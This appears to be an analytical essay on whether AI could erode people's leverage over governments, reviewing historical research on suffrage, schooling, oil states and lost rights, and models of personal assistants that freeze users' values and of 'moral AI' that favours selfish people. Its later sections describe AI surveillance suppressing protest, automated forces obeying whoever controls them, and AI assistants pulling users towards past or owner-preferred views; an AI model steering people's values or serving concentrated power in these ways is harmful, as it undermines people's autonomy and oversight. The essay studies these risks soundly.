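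Mass armies seem to have helped poorer people win the vote and heavier taxes on the rich. About two-fifths of British men could not vote in 1914. Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, partly because denying it to returning soldiers was hard to defend. Scheve and Stasavage found that countries with mass armies taxed the rich more heavily. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. They attribute the heavier taxes mainly to the argument that if the government conscripted poor men, it was only fair to tax the rich more. The state's need for soldiers and moral argument therefore worked together, and it is hard to tell which had more effect.

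The end of mass armies partly tests the theory, because it removed one kind of leverage. If people had kept their votes only because states needed soldiers, democracy should have weakened after 1970. Instead, the number of democracies more than doubled between 1975 and 2025, although top tax rates fell in many rich countries. But governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and that leverage may be why people kept their rights.

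### Votes to prevent a revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites gave poor men the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could have offered money instead, but the poor had no reason to believe that the payments would continue once the danger had passed. The vote made the promise of redistribution credible because poor men could use it to keep taxing the rich.

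Suppose redistribution would give the poor T a year. Let β be how much a payment next year is worth compared with one this year, and q the chance in any year that the poor can credibly threaten a revolution. In the model:

value of votes = T ÷ (1 − β)

value of a promise without votes = T × [1 + β × q ÷ (1 − β)]

The table uses invented numbers, with T at 1 and β at 0.95. It assumes a revolution would be worth 10 to the poor, so the elite must offer them at least that much.

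| Chance of a credible threat each year | Value of a promise | Value of votes | Cheapest way to prevent a revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 | 20 | Extend the vote |
| 80% | 16.2 | 20 | Redistribute without extending the vote |

A well-organised working class may be less likely to get the vote, because it can threaten the elite often enough to keep them paying for welfare. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before real democracy.

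Historical evidence from several countries fits the view that elites extended the vote to avoid revolt. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1832 reform, said "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 came a year before a second reform raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Sweden's conservatives accepted full democracy in 1918, after revolutions in Russia and Germany and mass protests at home.

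A reform that follows a riot might have happened anyway, so *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to estimate how threatened each European country's elite felt between 1820 and 1938. It found robust evidence that the threat of revolution led to wider voting rights, and some evidence that war did too. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* (Aidt, Leon and colleagues) reports similar results for Africa and for Britain's 1832 Reform Act.

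But fear of revolution doesn't explain every extension of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute British women's suffrage mostly to changed values, since the suffragettes' bombs and demonstrations never seriously threatened a revolution. Votes may also guarantee less redistribution than the model assumes. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later concluded that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality.

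Better weapons can make revolts less threatening to rulers. In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) tracked the spread of 29 repressive military technologies between 1820 and 2010. The weapons spread from the West faster than economic development did, so many poor countries had modern armies. Broadstreet's *The Perils of Modern Arms*, a summary of the research, reports that autocracies with better weapons than the median autocracy had were half as likely to become democracies as others with similar incomes. Wingender told Scientia, a science magazine, that modern autocrats need less money and fewer loyal men to protect them, so they have less reason to offer representation in return for taxes or conscription. This is some of the best historical evidence that technology can weaken people's leverage over their rulers.

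### Schools that taught obedience

Kulveit and colleagues give mass schooling as another example of leverage, because states that needed skilled workers had a reason to educate them. But Paglayan (2020), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education*, found that state-controlled primary schooling emerged about a century before democracy. In three-quarters of countries that democratised, most people already had access to primary school, and democracy on average had little or no effect on enrolment.

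In later research on 40 countries in Europe and Latin America, Paglayan argues that many governments built schools to make people obedient. After a civil war, primary enrolment eventually rose by about 11 percentage points more than it otherwise would have. Chile's government concentrated its new schools in former rebel provinces after the civil war of 1859. In Prussia, Frederick II wanted schools to teach village children enough morality to keep them from stealing or murdering, but not to teach them so much overall that they would leave to become clerks in the cities.

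In the United States, by contrast, almost all white men could already vote when the movement for common schools began in the 1830s, according to Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*.

In Paglayan's account, rulers built schools because people could rebel, and they intended the schools to make people less rebellious. Children still learned to read, which helped many of them live longer and find better work. People therefore benefited from their ability to rebel even though their rulers wanted to reduce it. A government that could keep order with machines would have less reason to build even this kind of school.

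### What oil did to governments

Oil states are the closest thing to a natural experiment, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing most of their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross analysed data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. He suggested three reasons. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on internal security, and oil wealth doesn't require the widespread schooling and skilled work that elsewhere helped people to organise.

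Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in many other ways. So they compared each country with its own past, using data that in some cases went back to the nineteenth century. Countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some results suggested the opposite. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. When they examined the later period separately, the harmful effect reappeared. Their reply is reasonable, since oil can make a government independent of its citizens only if the government receives the money. But it leaves a much shorter period for testing the theory.

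Norway found its large oil fields in 1969, when it had been a democracy for generations. It saves much of the income in a national fund and still taxes its citizens heavily. Botswana discovered diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and has held regular elections ever since. Its ruling party lost in 2024 after 58 years in power and left office peacefully. Both cases suggest that good institutions can survive a government's sudden wealth if they are in place first. However, most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if a government no longer needed its people.

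Oil states also show that people can be well off with little political power. Citizens of Qatar pay no income tax, live past eighty on average and have little say in government. Migrants do most of the country's work, yet until 2020 they generally needed their employer's permission to change jobs. The economy depended on migrants as a group, but an employer could replace almost any one of them, so they had little leverage.

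### Gains for people with little leverage

Some groups gained protection even though they had little leverage of their own. Enslaved people in the British Empire owed their gains partly to a campaign by people who were already free. Others also helped disabled people, pensioners and indigenous peoples, but in different ways.

In April 1977, more than a hundred disabled people occupied a government office in San Francisco for over three weeks. They wanted the government to enforce a ban on disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Black Panthers brought them meals, a machinists' union helped their delegation in Washington, and the government gave in. Disabled civilians had also benefited from soldiers' leverage. The United States began retraining disabled veterans in 1918 and extended the programme to civilians in 1920.

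Pensioners have more leverage than they seem to. Bismarck introduced old-age pensions in 1889 largely to win over workers, who expected to grow old. Today, retired people in many countries vote at higher rates than the young, and their children would have to support them if the state did not. Their protection depends on elections that affect policy and on younger people who have some power, rather than on their own work.

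Indigenous Australians made up about 1% of the population in 1967, when over 90% of voters approved constitutional changes in their favour. In 2023, about 60% of voters rejected a proposal for an Indigenous body to advise Parliament. These votes show that a majority can help people who have almost no power over it, but that such people depend heavily on the majority's goodwill.

These cases are evidence against the theory that only leverage matters, because many allies acted out of sympathy or principle. But those allies had votes, unions or jobs they could use to apply pressure. If nearly everyone lost leverage at the same time, disabled people and indigenous minorities would have far fewer powerful allies, and everyone else would also depend on the goodwill of whoever still had power.

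### People who lost their leverage

Gains do not always last once leverage is gone. In the Great Lakes region of North America, France and Britain competed for native allies and furs, which gave native peoples considerable bargaining power. After 1815 the United States faced no serious European rival there, and its settlers wanted land more than furs. In 1830 Congress passed a law to move native peoples west. In the south-east, the Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but soldiers still expelled the Cherokee in 1838. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of 16,000 Cherokee died.

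Nearly 180,000 black soldiers fought for the Union in the American Civil War, and afterward the Republican Party needed black votes in the South. Northern politicians later lost interest. In Louisiana, the number of black men registered to vote fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Landowners still needed black workers, but those workers could neither vote nor safely strike.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that elites cannot take back the vote once they have granted it, but their own historical account includes an exception. All French men won the vote after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions in 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them. These reversals all happened where democracy was new or excluded the victims, so they are a weaker warning for countries where nearly all adults have had the vote for a century.

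### What AI could take over

**Work.** American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people to do others, while AI could eventually replace human thought in nearly all of them. Employers would then lose little from strikes. People still do most paid work, and in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) call a world where people routinely delegate important dealings to AI agents a "future environment". But high wages would not prove that workers were safe, because in a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from earlier economic research, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do everything.

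Rich countries raise roughly half their revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, so they still depend heavily on people's earnings. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, governments could resemble oil states. A basic income would replace lost wages, but people would then depend on the government more than it depended on them.

Soldiers and police can refuse orders. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Automated forces might obey anyone who controlled them. But machines are still far from replacing soldiers. Russia and Ukraine use huge numbers of drones but still lose tens of thousands of soldiers a year, and conscription has returned in parts of Europe.

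Culture has always needed people to keep it going, which limits how much harm a custom can do. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes three ways AI could weaken this limit. AI could make most stories, songs and analysis, decide which of them people see, and replace the friends and teachers with whom people work out their values. The paper proposes an index of human influence over culture that would combine these changes with a measure of cultural diversity, but there is not yet evidence from it of how much influence people have lost.

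Sahoo worries that people might not notice the loss, because culture shapes the wants they judge it by. If that is right, satisfaction surveys could show no decline. But illness, early death and a shrinking ability to leave or object would still be visible.

Competition between states has often favoured those that educated their people. Suppose a government spends 100 on schools and later gains 150 from a more skilled workforce. If AI reduced that gain to 50, a rival that closed its schools and bought computers might pull ahead. Competition would still remove weak institutions, but it would no longer favour those that also benefit people. Nobody has yet observed this reversal across a whole economy.

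Protest works partly because it can stop factories, trains and offices, which rulers cannot ignore. It also shows people who are privately unhappy that others agree with them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance could let governments predict protests and stop them early, while automation could make strikes less damaging. The research on weapons suggests that rulers would use such an advantage, though it can't show how large the advantage would be.

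### A model of values that stop changing

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models what might happen if everyone used a personal AI assistant. Each assistant learns its user's values from past behaviour and acts on them, which also nudges the user back towards those values. Meanwhile, conditions change, so the values that would serve people best change too.

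In the simplest version, which has one user and conditions that change steadily, the user's values lag behind the best ones by:

lag = speed of change × (a + u) ÷ (u × l)

Here a is the strength of the assistant's pull, u is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user, and l is how fast the user learns from experience. The table uses the model's default values for the speed of change (0.002) and the user's learning rate (0.05).

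| Assistant's pull (a) | Assistant's updating (u) | User's lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

An assistant that updates slowly and pulls strongly on people's values makes the lag in those values six times as large, but faster updating removes most of the harm. In simulations of a sudden, extreme change, people with strongly aligned assistants stayed stuck with outdated values and kept using the assistants, which still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

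The problem grows if institutions follow public opinion. When institutions adjust to people's values as fast as people learn, the model implies that society changes at half the speed of the outside forces driving it. With a pull of 0.5 and updating of 0.1, it changes at a seventh of their speed. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because people hold back institutions, and institutions then give people less reason to change.

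Much of this result follows from the model's assumptions. Everyone has an assistant, the assistant only pulls towards the past, and no one is born or dies, although new generations often bring new values. The model also treats whatever values suit current conditions as the right ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the loss of human rights protections. An assistant that had kept Germans attached to their values of 1928 might have done a lot of good. The researchers suggest weakening the assistant's pull whenever users' values no longer suit their surroundings, but a real assistant would have to guess when that was happening.

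### A model in which moral AI helps selfish people

Ao and Wu ask whether AI that always behaves well could make people worse over time. In their model, pairs of strangers choose to cooperate or cheat. For example, each might earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other nothing. Some people are selfish, and the rest are "conditional cooperators", who like to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Conditional cooperators can't see their partner's type, so without AI they cooperate only if at least half the population shares their preferences.

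A moral AI acts for its user and cannot cheat. Others can see who uses one, so using it makes a promise to cooperate believable. Once conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population, some of them adopt it. If they make up 30%, just over half of them use moral AI, by Ao and Wu's formulas. Conditional cooperators then earn about 1.1 on average and selfish people about 1.6, whereas both would earn 1 without AI. Selfish people gain more because they can cheat users whose AI cannot cheat back.

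Ao and Wu assume that preferences become more common when they earn more. Conditional cooperators therefore decline to a sixth of the population, and then nobody uses moral AI and everyone cheats again. If a moral AI's safeguards occasionally fail, the decline can go further, because users keep the AI's good reputation and sometimes get to cheat.

The result depends heavily on people having to deal with whomever they meet. When people can refuse, there is a stable outcome in which everyone uses moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't, so selfish people have no advantage. Other outcomes still favour selfish people, so being able to refuse helps but is no guarantee. The model also leaves out reputation and repeated dealings, which often put cheats at a disadvantage. And people may pick up their values from parents and friends whether or not those values benefit them. The model is a good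 reason to let people and their AI agents avoid cheats, but weak evidence that moral AI would make people more selfish.

### Could people live well without power?

Some people reply that losing relative power need not make anyone's life worse. British aristocrats lost most of their political power between 1832 and 1911, yet many of their families stayed rich, and their descendants live longer on average than eighteenth-century dukes did. Kulveit and colleagues accept that something similar could happen with AI. People might own shares in a booming economy or receive generous payments, even as they lost control of its direction.

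As an invented example, suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while human income triples. People's share of income falls from 100% to 3%, but they can still buy three times as much if prices stay the same. If AI companies bid up land and energy until necessities cost five times as much, people could buy only 60% as much of them as before. People's relative power then matters because they and machines compete for the same things.

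The aristocrats also had advantages that most people lack. They owned large estates, and the middle-class politicians who replaced them wanted secure property too. Russia's nobles lost their land, and many lost their lives, when a government with no interest in protecting their property took power. People whose main asset is their ability to work would need someone to protect their income after their work stopped being useful.

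AI could also strengthen the parts of progress that depend on knowledge and argument. Cheap medical advice from an AI might help a mother who lives far from a clinic, and patient debate with one might persuade people to take strangers' interests seriously. In one experiment that Tomašev and colleagues cite, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But in another, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated AI moved towards its opinions. AI could therefore spread good arguments, but it could also spread whatever views its owners prefer.

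### What would settle the question

Countries will probably automate at different speeds, which would allow a better test than history has so far. If leverage matters most, governments that come to rely less on workers' taxes should later cut services or restrict elections more than similar governments that still rely on them. Workers whom AI replaced first should lose protections first, and countries with automated police should tolerate less protest. If established institutions matter more, old democracies should keep their courts, elections and public services even as labour's share of income falls. The evidence would be especially strong if they extended new rights to people who could no longer strike.

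Researchers would have to allow for the decline in democracy that began before AI could replace many workers, which workers' lost leverage can't explain. They would also have to check what people can actually do with their rights. The voting rules in Louisiana's 1898 constitution did not mention race, but they took the vote from nearly all the state's black voters.
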